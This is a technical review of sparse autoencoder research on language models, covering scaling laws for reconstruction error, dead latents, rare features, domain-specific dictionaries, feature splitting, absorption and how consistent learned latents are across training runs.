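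Gao and colleagues found that wider dictionaries were generally better on measures other than reconstruction. For each of 61 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as detecting sentiment or language, they looked for the single latent that best predicted the answer. In GPT-2 small, this latent generally predicted better when the dictionary was wider. With a wider dictionary, removing one latent also tended to affect fewer of the possible next tokens, as one would expect if latents corresponded to separate steps in the model's computation. The classification result is the weaker evidence of the two, because a wider dictionary offers more latents to choose from.

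Interpretability is harder to score when latents are more specific. Gao and colleagues describe a latent that was active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". An automated test gave a high score to the explanation "stop", which covers every case where the latent was active but also many where it wasn't. They expect such errors to become more serious as dictionaries grow. They acknowledge that many activations of their latents, especially in GPT-4, did not yet have a single clear meaning.

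### Anthropic's scaling laws and dead latents

Anthropic's interpretability team published scaling laws for dictionaries in April 2024, based on SAEs for the third layer of a four-layer transformer. They tracked the whole training loss, which was the squared error plus five times an L1 penalty, so a fall in loss can come from better reconstruction, a smaller penalty or both. Sparsity can also change while the loss barely moves. In some cases, halving the width and training for twice as long changed the error and the penalty by less than 1% but cut the number of active latents by 30%. The team warned that the link between loss and usefulness was imperfect and might break down at sufficient scale.

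A month later, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, applied the same approach to the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, whose size Anthropic has not disclosed. The loss again fell approximately as a power law in compute. As compute increased, the best width grew somewhat faster than the best number of training steps. They trained three dictionaries, each with fewer than 300 latents active on the average token, and used these trends to choose the length of training and the learning rate for the largest. Their power law isn't directly comparable with the one for GPT-4, because it describes a different loss and lets the number of active latents vary.

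Many of the latents in the larger dictionaries were dead by the usual test on 10 million tokens:

| Width | Dead latents | Live latents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.0 million | 2% | 1.0 million |
| 4.2 million | 35% | 2.7 million |
| 33.6 million | 65% | 11.7 million |

The widest dictionary had 32 times as many latents as the narrowest but only about 11 times as many live ones. In April the team had reported fewer than 1% dead latents with its new training method and had seen no problems at widths in the single-digit millions, but those results came from small models and did not predict the results on Sonnet well.

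Latents die because training improves only those that contribute to the reconstruction, so one that stops activating rarely recovers. Gao and colleagues found that up to 90% of latents died without countermeasures. They reduced this to 7% in their dictionary of 16 million latents by making two changes. They initialized each latent's encoder weights to match its decoder direction, so that at first it responded to the same pattern it would add to the reconstruction. They also added a second loss that trains dead latents to reconstruct the residual. Their dictionary was half as wide as Anthropic's largest but had more live latents, about 15 million against 12 million.

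Dead latents distort a scaling law when their share grows with dictionary width. If error depended only on the number of live latents, with an exponent of 0.163, and live latents increased as slowly as they did in the Sonnet dictionaries, plotting error against the total number of latents would give an exponent of only about 0.11. Some of the apparent difficulty of explaining a large model could then come from flaws in training the dictionary. The count of dead latents can also include some that work correctly. A latent that detects something occurring once in 10 million tokens has a 37% chance of never activating in a sample of 10 million tokens, and would then be counted as dead.

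Several prominent dictionaries published after May 2024 are smaller than Anthropic's, which has 34 million latents. They include Gao and colleagues' (June 2024), all of those in Gemma Scope (August 2024), and the 10-million-latent transcoders that Ameisen and colleagues trained in 2025. At the rates in the GPT-4 fit, doubling a dictionary's width at k = 32 would reduce a total error of 30% to about 29%, so researchers have good reason to use their compute to cover more layers or improve the method instead.

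### Whether the architecture changes the exponent

A new SAE design can lower the error by a constant factor or make it fall faster with width. A constant factor reduces the error by the same proportion at every width, while a larger exponent helps more as the dictionary gets wider. If the reducible error currently falls with an exponent of 0.163, a design that raised the exponent to 0.22 would cut the widening needed to halve that error from 71-fold to 23-fold.

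Gao and colleagues found some evidence that design can affect the slope. With 128 active latents and widths between roughly 10,000 and 100,000, error fell faster for TopK SAEs than for SAEs with a ReLU and an L1 penalty. Their plot shows total error, however, so the steeper curve could reflect either a larger exponent or a lower floor. Anthropic's researchers reported in Transformer Circuits Thread that they had replicated TopK's advantage over L1 in reconstruction, and that Gated SAEs, which compute separately whether a latent is active and how strongly, performed about as well as TopK. Both designs may reconstruct better because they avoid the L1 penalty's tendency to shrink the latents' values.

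Other designs mainly reduce the compute needed for training. *Efficient Dictionary Learning with Switch Sparse Autoencoders* (Mudide, Engels and colleagues, October 2024) divides one large dictionary among many small SAEs, called experts. A router sends each activation to a single expert, so the computer evaluates only that expert's latents. On GPT-2 small with k = 32, these Switch SAEs often reached the same error as ordinary TopK SAEs with about a tenth of the compute. If they gave the same tenfold saving on GPT-4, where reducible error scales as compute to the power −0.084, using the saved compute for more training would lower that error by about 18%.

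Mudide and colleagues found that Switch SAEs had higher reconstruction error than ordinary SAEs of equal width. Each expert works independently, so several have to learn the same common features, and between 5% and 10% of the latents were near-duplicates of another latent. The gap narrowed as the dictionaries grew, so the error of Switch SAEs fell faster with width over the range tested, but only because it started higher. Extending that steeper slope beyond the point where the two curves meet would be a mistake.

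More recent designs often have aims other than reconstruction. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) compares five designs on DINOv2, a vision model. One of them, the Matryoshka SAE, reconstructs activations at several widths at once, and another, MP-SAE, selects its latents one at a time. With about 32 active latents and equal width, the ReLU SAE left 7% of the variance unexplained and the other four left 4% or 5%. The designs differed much more in how closely dictionaries from two training runs agreed, with one score ranging from 0.67 for Matryoshka to 0.90 for TopK. Because the comparison used a single width, it can't be used to estimate the exponent relating error to width.

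Zaher and colleagues estimated exponents for JumpReLU SAEs, using all 844 Gemma Scope dictionaries for the residual streams of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. Most layers have dictionaries of only two widths, too few to estimate a floor, so they first fitted a power law without one. At k = 50, the exponent five-sixths of the way through each model was within about 0.03 of GPT-4's exponent at the same relative depth, 0.181. They suggest the two SAE architectures may scale similarly.

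The agreement is less impressive than it looks, because 0.181 is the exponent in Gao and colleagues' formula with a floor. Omitting the floor makes the exponent smaller, since a constant that doesn't shrink flattens the whole curve. Applying a power law without a floor to the values that the GPT-4 formula gives between 16,000 and 65,000 latents yields an exponent of about 0.10. At three layers of Gemma 2 2B that have dictionaries of more widths, Zaher and colleagues fitted both forms of the law:

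| SAEs, at k = 50 | Exponent with a floor | Exponent without a floor |
| --- | --- | --- |
| TopK, one layer of GPT-4 | 0.18 | about 0.10 (calculated from the fit) |
| JumpReLU, three layers of Gemma 2 2B | 0.38–0.40 | 0.12–0.23 |

By either method, the error fell faster with width for Gemma than for GPT-4. When the fit includes a floor, halving the reducible error takes about 6 times the width for Gemma and 46 times for GPT-4. The subject models, layers and treatment of the activations also differ, so this comparison doesn't show that JumpReLU scales better than TopK. The token budgets for the Gemma dictionaries grew more slowly than their width, so the widest ones are the furthest from convergence and have higher errors than they would if fully trained. This bends the curve in a way that could look like a floor, and fitting one could overstate the exponent of the reducible error.

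The exponent also depends on the layer. In fits without a floor, it nearly doubles between two layers of the same small model, even though the dictionaries use the same architecture. Researchers can therefore learn little about a new design from its exponent unless they train the old and new SAEs to convergence on the same layer and fit both with the same formula.

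## Rare features and the dictionary size they demand

Error may fall slowly as dictionaries grow because language models have far more features than any dictionary has latents, and most of these features are rare. If an SAE learns common features first, each additional latent captures a feature that appears on fewer tokens and so removes less error. The residual would then consist mainly of features the dictionary has not learned, and a large enough dictionary would remove it. There is good evidence that SAEs learn features roughly in order of frequency, but much weaker evidence about how much of the residual comes from rare features.

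### From feature frequencies to a power law

Michaud and colleagues derive the power law in a simplified setting where each feature has a direction perpendicular to all the others and a strength of either 0 or 1, and each latent responds to only one feature. The loss on a token is then the sum of the losses on the features present.

Let pᵢ be the share of tokens on which feature i is present, with features numbered from most to least common. Each time a feature occurs, it adds 1 to the loss if it has no latent, or λ, the sparsity penalty for one active latent, if it has one. Assigning a latent to feature i therefore lowers the average loss by pᵢ(1 − λ), which is largest for the most common features, so the best dictionary with n latents covers only the n most common features.

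Now suppose that the frequencies follow a power law, pᵢ = C i^−(1+α), with α greater than zero. The average squared error is the combined frequency of all the missing features, which an integral approximates:

Σ pᵢ over all i > n  ≈  ∫ C i^−(1+α) di from n to ∞  =  (C/α) n^−α

The frequency of the next feature falls as n^−(1+α), but the error falls only as n^−α because every missing feature contributes to it. This error has the same form as the reducible error in the GPT-4 law, with α as the width exponent.

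As an example, let C = 1 and α = 0.5. The average token then has about 2.6 features, and dictionaries of three widths give these results:

| Width | Frequency of the rarest feature learned | Missing features per token | Share of squared length missing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | once in 1,000 tokens | 0.2 | 7.7% |
| 10,000 | once in a million tokens | 0.02 | 0.77% |
| 1 million | once in a billion tokens | 0.002 | 0.08% |

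Each hundredfold increase in width cuts the error tenfold. The last step adds 990,000 features to the dictionary but reduces the missing share by only 0.7 percentage points. A smaller α makes the missing share much larger. With α = 0.163, the width exponent for GPT-4 at 32 active latents, the same three dictionaries would miss about 43%, 20% and 10%.

The derivation only partly matches the GPT-4 results. Since α depends only on how often features occur, the derivation doesn't explain the floor in Gao and colleagues' fit or why their exponent rises with the number of active latents. The order of learning also assumes that features are equally strong. If they differ in strength, the benefit of a latent depends on the feature's frequency times its average squared strength, so an SAE may learn a rare but strong feature before a common but weak one. The number of features is also less certain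 if one multi-dimensional feature takes up many latents.

Nobody has measured α directly. Michaud and colleagues suggest that it might be inferred from language models' scaling laws, since a larger model may reduce its loss by learning rarer features. Two well-known studies found that loss falls as a power of parameter count, with exponents of 0.07 and 0.34. GPT-4's width exponents lie between these values, but the range is too wide for this to be very informative. Halving the error would take about 20,000 times the width with an exponent of 0.07 and about 8 times with 0.34.

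Michaud and colleagues also ranked the latents of two Gemma Scope dictionaries by how often each was active. Between the 100th and the 10,000th latent, frequency fell with a slope of −0.74 in one dictionary and −0.57 in the other. They read these slopes as an α of roughly 0.5 to 0.7, but in their own formula the slope is −(1 + α), so α would be −0.26 and −0.43. Frequencies can't fall that slowly over an unlimited list of features, because the average token would then have infinitely many active features. Either the curve steepens among rarer features or latents are a poor guide to features. Michaud and colleagues warn that the two may not correspond one to one.

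SAEs can learn common features first even when the directions aren't exactly perpendicular. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) prove a related result for sparse sums of directions that may overlap somewhat. A near-optimal dictionary with a suitable sparsity level approximately recovers the most prevalent features in its data, and a larger dictionary recovers more of the same list. The proof requires that any two features sometimes occur apart. To illustrate why a small dictionary wouldn't just merge features, they consider someone who usually sees a tree beside a sidewalk. One word for both saves space, but describing a tree alone would then take a second word to cancel the sidewalk.

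The theorem predicts that features in a small dictionary will reappear in every larger one. Peng and colleagues trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on two embedding models, which turn a text into a vector for tasks such as search. In the dictionaries with about 4,000 latents, about 70% of the latents had matches in all five larger sizes. This supports a stable order of learning, although the other 30% lacked a match in at least one size. The result doesn't show that features still missing from the largest dictionary account for its residual, and embedding models may differ from models that generate text.

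### Concepts missing from Claude 3 Sonnet's dictionaries

Templeton and colleagues tested whether a concept's frequency predicts whether a dictionary has a latent for it. They gave Claude 3 Sonnet a phrase ending in the concept, such as "The physicist Richard Feynman", and recorded the five latents most active on the last token. Sonnet then wrote an explanation of each latent from text that activated it, and a human rater decided whether any explanation singled out the concept. An explanation that described mid-20th-century physicists and "especially" Feynman barely qualified, while one that mentioned him only as an example of such physicists did not.

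Sonnet could list all the London boroughs and name dozens of streets in many of them. But the researchers found latents for only about 60% of the boroughs in the largest dictionary, which had 34 million latents. They concluded that the model probably has many more features than they had extracted.

For a more systematic test, they chose 100 to 200 concepts in each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables. They preferred concepts with an unambiguous one-word name and counted how often that word occurred in text similar to the SAEs' training data. The count was imperfect because some words, such as "lead", have other common meanings. In every category, common concepts usually had a latent and rare ones usually didn't. Larger dictionaries had latents for rarer concepts. The frequency above which concepts usually had a latent was roughly the same across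 categories.

A dictionary had a 50% chance of containing a concept when the concept's frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of live latents. For the largest dictionary, which had about 12 million live latents, this was slightly less than one occurrence per 12 million tokens. When the researchers multiplied each concept's frequency by the number of live latents, the curves for the three dictionaries nearly coincided.

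They suggest a link with Zipf's law, under which the nth most common item occurs about 1/n times as often as the most common one. If an SAE learns features in order of frequency and those frequencies follow this law, 11 times as many live latents should lower the threshold by a factor of 11, which is close to what they found. In Michaud and colleagues' notation, Zipf's law corresponds to α = 0. With α = 0.5, the threshold would have fallen by a factor of about 38. A small positive α is harder to rule out with only three dictionaries, since α = 0.163 would give a factor of 17.

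Frequency could matter in training either Sonnet or the SAE. Sonnet may never have developed a distinct feature for an element that its training text rarely mentioned, or it may have the feature but the SAE's training data contained too few examples for the SAE to learn it. Templeton and colleagues couldn't separate these causes because the SAEs' training data closely resembled Sonnet's. The borough example suggests that the SAE is at least partly responsible, since Sonnet could name the boroughs.

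A concept without its own latent isn't necessarily left in the residual. As the researchers point out, latents for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together identify New York City. A similar combination could describe a borough, and the reconstruction would then retain that information without a latent for the borough. The test also considered only the five most active latents, so it could miss one that responded more weakly. But some additions to the larger dictionaries looked like new concepts. The two larger dictionaries had a group of earthquake latents close to those for San Francisco, while none of the nearest latents in the smallest dictionary seemed related to earthquakes.

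### Features seen once in a billion tokens

In Anthropic's July 2024 *Circuits Updates*, Chris Olah called the missing features the "dark matter" of neural networks, after the matter astronomers know only through its influence. The Sonnet dictionary had latents for some San Francisco neighborhoods, but Claude also knew about small coffee shops and street intersections in the city. Olah assumed that each neighborhood has at least a hundred businesses, streets and parks. If each of these has its own feature, the model has at least a hundred times as many features as the dictionary found, and the missing ones are correspondingly rarer.

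People are a similar example. Claude knew who Olah was, but the dictionary was far from having a latent for him. Olah also said there might be features for memorized passages, each active only on its own passage, and that these could be extremely numerous. He thought rare features might be the vast majority of all features, though individually less important, and that those below some frequency might remain impossible to find without a large gain in efficiency. He suggested studying them indirectly.

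The argument is weakest in its step from facts to features. A model that has learned about a hundred coffee shops might represent each one with a combination of features for the neighborhood, the type of business and the words in its name. New York City is an example of the same problem, so counting the facts a model has learned doesn't give a lower bound on its number of features. Olah presented the argument as a suggestion, in updates meant to be read like a colleague's informal remarks at a lab meeting.

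Based on their frequency threshold, Templeton and colleagues expected a dictionary to need about a billion live latents before one of them uniquely represented a concept that appears once in a billion tokens. If 65% of latents died, as in the largest Sonnet dictionary, it would need nearly three billion latents in total.

Such a dictionary would also need much more data. If an SAE needs a fixed number of examples of each feature to learn it, the training data must grow in proportion to the number of features. If that number were 1,000, for illustration, learning a feature that occurs once in a billion tokens would take a trillion tokens. Assuming the same share of dead latents, going from 12 million live latents to a billion would take about 85 times as many latents and as much data, and so about 7,000 times the compute.

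This doesn't necessarily conflict with Gao and colleagues' finding of slower growth in data for GPT-4, about n^0.65, because they defined convergence by total error. According to *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a benchmark that tests SAEs on artificial features, very frequent features dominate the reconstruction loss and very rare ones are hard to learn. Total error could therefore level off while an SAE is still learning its rarest features.

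*Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025) makes the same criticism of squared error and proposes averaging the error over features instead, so that rare and common features count equally. In small synthetic experiments where feature frequencies followed a power law, this average was closely related to the stability of the learned dictionaries, while squared error was not. Calculating it requires comparing each learned component with the true one, which researchers know for synthetic data but not for language models.

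Even a very large number of missing features could account for only a small part of the residual. If a dictionary covers the 12 million most common features, the model might have a hundred times as many. Assuming that all features have equal strength and perpendicular directions, and that their frequencies follow Zipf's law, the missing features make up about 21% of the squared length of the activations. If frequencies fall more steeply, with α = 0.5, they make up about 0.02%. Anthropic's dictionaries left up to 35% of the variance in Sonnet unexplained, so missing features could be a large part of that under Zipf's law but almost none of it under the steeper fall. The threshold results support the slower fall of Zipf's law, but they come from concepts with one-word names, which may not be typical of a model's features.

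Templeton and colleagues thought it quite likely that they had found orders of magnitude fewer features than Sonnet's middle layer contains. They had no estimate of the total and didn't know how they would recognize a complete set. They believed that extracting every feature from every layer with their methods would take much more compute than training the model. They hoped for SAEs that need less compute, perhaps built from many small experts, and for methods that learn rare features from less data.

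### Dictionaries trained on one subject

If an SAE misses features because they are rare in its training data, it should learn more of them from text in which they are more common. Suppose medical text makes up 1% of a corpus and a medical feature appears only there. If the feature appears once in 100 million tokens of the whole corpus, it appears once in a million tokens of the medical text. Training on the medical text alone moves the feature up the frequency ranking and frees latents that would otherwise go to law, sport or computer code.

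In *Resurrecting the Salmon*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025) trained JumpReLU SAEs on layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, using 195,000 medical questions and answers (about 50 million tokens). They compared these with Gemma Scope SAEs, which were trained on general text. For the 9B model, they trained seven widths between about 16,000 and a million latents. The medical SAEs explained about 15% to 20% more variance across the sparsity levels tested. The model's loss also rose less when the medical SAEs' reconstructions replaced its activations.

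The latents also looked more specialized. The researchers' examples from the medical dictionaries include latents for infectious mononucleosis, the bacterial enzyme catalase and the hair cells of the inner ear. Those from Gemma Scope include a mix of latents for medical imaging and for common words, such as "often", forms of "get" and the articles "a" and "an". These are selected examples, so they illustrate the difference but don't show how large it is.

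O'Neill and colleagues cite a similar result on refusal, where a chat model declines a request. In 2024, Kissane and colleagues found that SAEs trained on chat data had latents for refusal, while SAEs trained on pretraining text lacked them. Refusals are presumably much more common in chats, so this result also fits the view that an SAE learns what is frequent in its training data. An auditor's choice of training text can therefore determine whether a dictionary includes latents for a behavior relevant to safety.

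The medical results are consistent with the rarity explanation, but other factors could also have contributed. Any SAE is likely to do better on text that resembles its training data, partly because of rare concepts but also because of features such as layout and vocabulary. The medical corpus was unusually uniform, with about 183,000 of its 195,000 examples coming from a single collection of entrance-exam questions. The paper's main text doesn't describe a separate medical test set, so some of the gain could come from fitting the training examples. A stronger test would measure whether the improvement was greatest on tokens with concepts rare in general text but common in medicine.

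The experiment was also too small to capture the rarest features, since one that occurs once in 10 million medical tokens would appear only about five times in the corpus. O'Neill and colleagues conclude that dictionaries of reasonable size can learn all the features needed for a domain, but this goes well beyond their evidence. They tried only medicine, and covering everything a model does would take a very large number of separate dictionaries. Researchers also have to choose a subject in advance for each narrow dictionary, which makes this approach poorly suited to finding dangers nobody has anticipated.

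O'Neill and colleagues' analysis of the residual suggests that narrowing the training data reduces only part of it. Engels and colleagues found that a linear function of the original activation can predict about half of an SAE's error vector. O'Neill and colleagues treat this predictable part as a sign of features the SAE has not learned. The medical dictionaries' errors were less predictable than Gemma Scope's, but the share of variance still unexplained after adding the linear prediction to the reconstruction was higher. O'Neill and colleagues describe this nonlinear remainder as smaller, which contradicts their own measure. If the measure is right, training on medical text reduced the part of the residual that appears to come from missing features and left more of the part that may have another cause.

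## Feature splitting and whether latents count features

Only some of the latents added in a wider dictionary capture features the smaller one lacked. Many others divide an old latent's cases into narrower groups or combine several old latents into one. The rarity explanation assumes that every added latent captures a missing feature. When researchers doubled the size of a small dictionary for GPT-2 small, about two-fifths of the latents in the larger one were new and the rest closely resembled old ones. The number of latents is therefore a poor count of features, and the size of the error depends on the dictionary's width, its sparsity level and even the random seed used in training.

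### How one latent becomes several

In feature splitting, several narrower latents in a larger dictionary replace one latent in a smaller one. Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic described it in 2023 in a one-layer language model. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) repeats their example of base64, a way of writing data as a string of letters, digits and a few symbols. The dictionary with 512 latents had one for base64. The dictionary with 4,096 had three, one for letters, one for digits and one for base64 that encodes ASCII text, and the dictionary with 16,384 had many more.

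The split between letters and digits reflects a difference in what the model predicts. The tokenizer merges neighboring digits into one token, so after a single digit the next token is unlikely to be another digit. Accordingly, the digit latent promoted digits much less than the letter latent did. Whether the model has one base64 feature or three depends on what counts as a feature. Bricken and colleagues conjectured that an unlimited dictionary would return an idealized set of true features, which smaller dictionaries summarize. If so, splitting would eventually stop, and the number of latents at that point would be a meaningful count of features.

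A wider dictionary can also lose the general concept. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives the example of a punctuation latent that splits into latents for commas, periods and question marks, although the model's behavior may depend on the general category. Peng and colleagues predict that such losses are temporary, and that a wide enough dictionary with a suitable sparsity level has latents for both the general concept and its subtypes. They tested this on two embedding models, using hierarchies of word prefixes, geography and species. Dictionaries with about 65,000 or 131,000 latents, the two largest widths, were best at recovering every level. In some cases, recovery of the general concept fell and then rose as the dictionary grew.

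### Absorption

In absorption, a general latent remains in the dictionary but stops responding to some of its cases because a more specific latent responds to them instead. Chanin and colleagues introduced the term in 2024. In an example from *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026), a latent for words that start with S doesn't respond to "short".

The sparsity penalty favors such gaps. *Tree SAE* (2026) uses the example of a latent for female names and another for the name Lily. Suppose the model has a feature for each, with perpendicular unit-length directions g and s, so that the activation for "Lily" is g + s. A faithful dictionary reconstructs it with two latents, each with the value 1. In an absorbing dictionary, the Lily latent points along g + s and reconstructs the activation by itself with a value of 1.41, while the female-name latent stays at zero. Both reconstructions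 are perfect, but absorption needs one active latent instead of two and lowers the L1 penalty from 2 to 1.41. Absorption adds no reconstruction error as long as the Lily feature never occurs without the female-name feature.

*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* treats absorption as a form of splitting in which one of the narrower categories is "none of the others". But absorption can affect a count differently from other splitting. The absorbing dictionary still has the right total, with two latents for two features, but the Lily latent has the wrong direction and the female-name latent is active too rarely. An auditor who used the female-name latent to find text about women would miss every mention of Lily. Shi and colleagues report mean absorption rates of up to about 0.35 across a range of dictionaries, with higher rates in wider and sparser ones.

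### Stitching dictionaries together

In *Stitching SAEs of different sizes*, Bussmann and Leask tested how much of a wider dictionary is new by moving latents from one SAE to another. They trained eight SAEs with an L1 penalty on the residual stream at layer 8 of GPT-2 small, doubling the width from 768 latents up to 98,304. For each latent in the larger of two SAEs, they found the latent in the smaller one with the highest cosine similarity, which is 1 for directions that coincide and 0 for perpendicular ones. They then added the larger SAE's latent to the smaller SAE and measured the change in squared error. A latent that carries information the smaller SAE lacks should lower the error, while one that repeats what it already has should raise it, because the reconstruction then includes the same component twice.

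They labeled a latent "novel" if its highest similarity was 0.7 or less, and a "reconstruction" latent if it was higher. Adding each of 1,536 latents to the SAE with 768 gave these results:

| Type of latent | Lowered the error | Raised the error | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Novel | 628 | 29 | 657 |
| Reconstruction | 281 | 598 | 879 |

The similarity test classed 43% of the larger dictionary's latents as new, although the post's summary puts the share at about 35%. Judged by their effect on error, 59% of the latents added something. Bussmann and Leask describe the similarity threshold as somewhat arbitrary. It agreed with the effect on error for 80% of the latents.

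One novel latent responds to the phrase "make sure". The closest latent in the smaller SAE, with a similarity of only 0.35, responds to words such as "suggest" and "note". The smaller SAE's error was 21% higher than the larger one's when the "make sure" latent was inactive and 31% higher when it was active, as one would expect if the smaller SAE lacked that information.

Adding all 657 novel latents cut the smaller SAE's error by almost 10%, about half the difference in error between the two SAEs. Bussmann and Leask then replaced groups of old latents with the reconstruction latents that resembled them. Most of these swaps raised the error when done alone, but they reduced the number of active latents. Leask and colleagues found that the swaps lowered the error on average when the novel latents were already in place. Both kinds of latent therefore help reduce the error as SAEs get wider,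 but only the novel latents add new information.

The same procedure worked on two Gemma Scope dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B, with 16,384 and 32,768 latents, but the best threshold was 0.4 instead of 0.7. This makes it hard to compare the share of "new" latents across models.

Bussmann and Leask also built a pooled dictionary from seven SAEs with 97,536 latents in total. They started with the smallest SAE and worked upward, keeping only latents with a similarity below 0.7 to every latent already kept, and then retrained the decoder. They kept about 40,000 latents, or 41%. This dictionary reconstructed activations better than the SAE with 98,304 latents, which suggests that much of the larger dictionary was redundant for reconstruction. However, the comparison favors the pooled dictionary because pooling increases the number of active latents. An earlier version with about 10,500 latents had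 110 active on the average token, compared with 44 for an ordinary SAE with 12,288 latents.

### Latents made of other latents

Some reconstruction latents resembled several latents in the smaller SAE at once, which splitting alone doesn't explain. Leask and colleagues illustrate the cause with a network that represents three colors and three shapes. A dictionary with six latents can describe a blue square with two of them, "blue" and "square", while a dictionary with nine can use a single latent for each combination. The nine-latent code is sparser, so it has a lower training loss, even though the network has only six features. With 100 colors and 100 shapes, there would be 200 features and 10,000 combinations.

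The similarity threshold is a poor test for latents that combine several directions. An equal mixture of two perpendicular directions has a similarity of 0.71 with each, so it just qualifies as a reconstruction latent, while an equal mixture of three has a similarity of 0.58 with each and counts as novel. Only 29 of the 657 novel latents raised the error, so few of the 657 can have been pure repetitions, but some could still mix old information with new.

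Leask and colleagues trained a meta-SAE to break such latents into parts. A meta-SAE is an SAE trained on the latent directions of another SAE. Theirs had 2,304 meta-latents and used an average of four to reconstruct each of the 49,152 latent directions of a GPT-2 SAE. The latent for Albert Einstein broke down into meta-latents for scientists, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words that begin with a capital E.

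The meta-SAE explained 55% of the variance of the latent directions. By a rough calculation, the best four out of 2,304 random directions would explain only about 5% of another random direction in GPT-2 small's 768 dimensions, so the latents overlap far more than chance would produce. Given descriptions of one latent's meta-latents, GPT-4o-mini picked the right latent out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The meta-latents resembled the latents of ordinary SAEs of similar width, and using those SAEs' directions in the meta-SAE made its reconstructions only slightly worse.

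These results show that the directions in a wide dictionary share recognizable parts, but not that GPT-2 builds its representation of Einstein from them. The unexplained 45% of the variance could include whatever is specific to him, and a model could have a separate Einstein feature that points partly in the same direction as related concepts.

A theorem by Peng and colleagues helps determine when combined latents can replace the original features. It assumes that up to K features are active at a time, that all combinations of K occur, that feature strengths vary freely, and that the overlap between feature directions is limited. Then, to reproduce every activation exactly, any dictionary of finite width must sometimes use at least K active latents, and a dictionary with fewer latents than features must sometimes use at least 2K. The colors and shapes violate these assumptions because no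 object is both red and blue and every feature has the same strength. If "blue" and "square" varied in strength independently, a single blue-square latent would fit only one ratio between them. How much a wide dictionary combines features should therefore depend on how freely the model's features occur together and vary in strength, which nobody has measured, and on whether the SAE can use enough active latents to represent them separately.

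### Covering one feature with many latents

An SAE can also use extra latents to represent features with more than one dimension. Michaud and colleagues call these feature manifolds and use the circle as their simplest case. They trained ReLU SAEs, with an L1 penalty, on points from a circle of radius 1. As the number of latents grew from 4 to 8 and 24, each latent responded to a shorter arc, a pattern they call tiling.

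Four latents, pointing up, down, left and right, can reconstruct every point on the circle exactly. A point at the far right needs one latent with the value 1, but a point halfway between right and up needs two at 0.71 each, which add up to 1.41 and so incur a larger L1 penalty. For N evenly spaced latents and perfect reconstruction, the average sum is tan(π/N)/(π/N), or 1.27 for 4 latents, 1.05 for 8 and 1.006 for 24. Each added latent therefore reduces the loss a little, even though the circle is still one feature.

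Michaud and colleagues extended their model of features that need only one latent each to cover this case. They again assumed frequencies proportional to i^−(1+α), but let the loss on feature i fall as mᵢ^−β, where mᵢ is the number of latents that the SAE devotes to it. The best dictionary distributes its n latents so that one more would bring the same gain on any feature it has found, which gives

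mᵢ ∝ i^−γ, with γ = (1 + α)/(1 + β)

The result depends on which exponent is larger:

| | β above α | β below α |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Features found | proportional to n | proportional to n^((1+β)/(1+α)) |
| Total loss | proportional to n^−α | proportional to n^−β |

When β is above α, extra latents on a common feature soon help little, and the number of features found grows in proportion to the width. When β is below α, the most common features take up a constant share of the dictionary at any width. For example, with α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, a dictionary ten times as wide finds only about five times as many features. The loss follows a power law in both cases, so we can't tell from the shape of a scaling curve whether added latents are finding new features.

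A single manifold is enough to cause the problem. In the simulation where 100 million latents found only 3 million features, only the most common feature was a manifold, and α was 0.5. A hand calculation that ignores the sparsity penalty explains the size of the effect. Adding one more latent to the manifold lowers the loss by βm^−(1+β), where m is the number of latents already on it. Using that latent for the next undiscovered feature lowers the loss by D^−(1+α), where D is the number of features found. With β = 0.05, the two gains are equal when m is about 97 million and D is about 3 million.

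Michaud and colleagues measured a β this small, about 0.05, for the surfaces of spheres in six to eight dimensions, and the loss was still falling at 10,000 latents. But every point on such a surface is the same distance from the center, whereas real features vary in strength. When the researchers used points at distances between 0.5 and 2, the loss stopped falling at about two latents per dimension, one for each sign. A circle would then take four latents, and an eight-dimensional feature would take sixteen. The number of latents would still exceed the number of features, but only by a limited factor. Michaud and colleagues consider this probably the strongest argument that manifolds don't distort the scaling of real SAEs.

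They also looked for signs of tiling in Gemma Scope dictionaries for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. Latents that tile a circle or another low-dimensional feature should have neighbors that point in almost the same direction, but few latents had such neighbors. In some dictionaries, between 10 and 100 latents had a neighbor with a similarity above 0.97. In the one dictionary the researchers examined closely, all of these neighbors were dead. This is decent evidence against tiling of features with few dimensions, but weaker evidence for features with many. If 10,000 directions were spread at random over a sphere in eight dimensions, each would typically have a nearest neighbor with a similarity only a little above 0.9.

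### Different latents from the same data

If latents were features, training an SAE twice on the same activations should give roughly the same latents. Paulo and Belrose (2025) tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, using TopK SAEs for the sixth MLP layer of Pythia 160M. Each SAE had 32,768 latents and was trained on the same eight billion tokens in the same order. The SAEs differed only in the random seed, which sets the starting weights.

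Paulo and Belrose paired each latent in one SAE with a latent in the other, using an algorithm that maximized the average similarity between pairs. They counted a latent as shared if matching by encoder weights and matching by decoder weights both paired it with the same latent, with a similarity of at least 0.7 each time. Only 42% of latents were shared. For SAEs with about 131,000 latents trained on an MLP in Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%.

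They then trained seven more SAEs on Pythia. Even with eight other dictionaries to match, about 35% of the latents in an average dictionary had no counterpart. The runs therefore cannot simply be finding random selections from a fixed pool of features. If they were, and every latent had a 42% chance of appearing in any other run, only about 1% would be missing from all eight. Some latents must recur in almost every run while others hardly ever do. The latents that rarely recur could come from a vast supply of rare features, or they could be arbitrary ways of dividing up the same activations.

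The evidence on these two explanations is mixed. As the first explanation predicts, the most frequently active latents tended to appear in all nine dictionaries and the rarest in only one, but many unmatched latents were also active often. Shared latents had better descriptions on average, though some unmatched ones were easy to describe, such as a latent for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. However, latents in dictionaries with near-random directions can also have convincing descriptions. Absorption is an unlikely cause, because it is worse when fewer latents are active, whereas agreement between the dictionaries fell when more were active.

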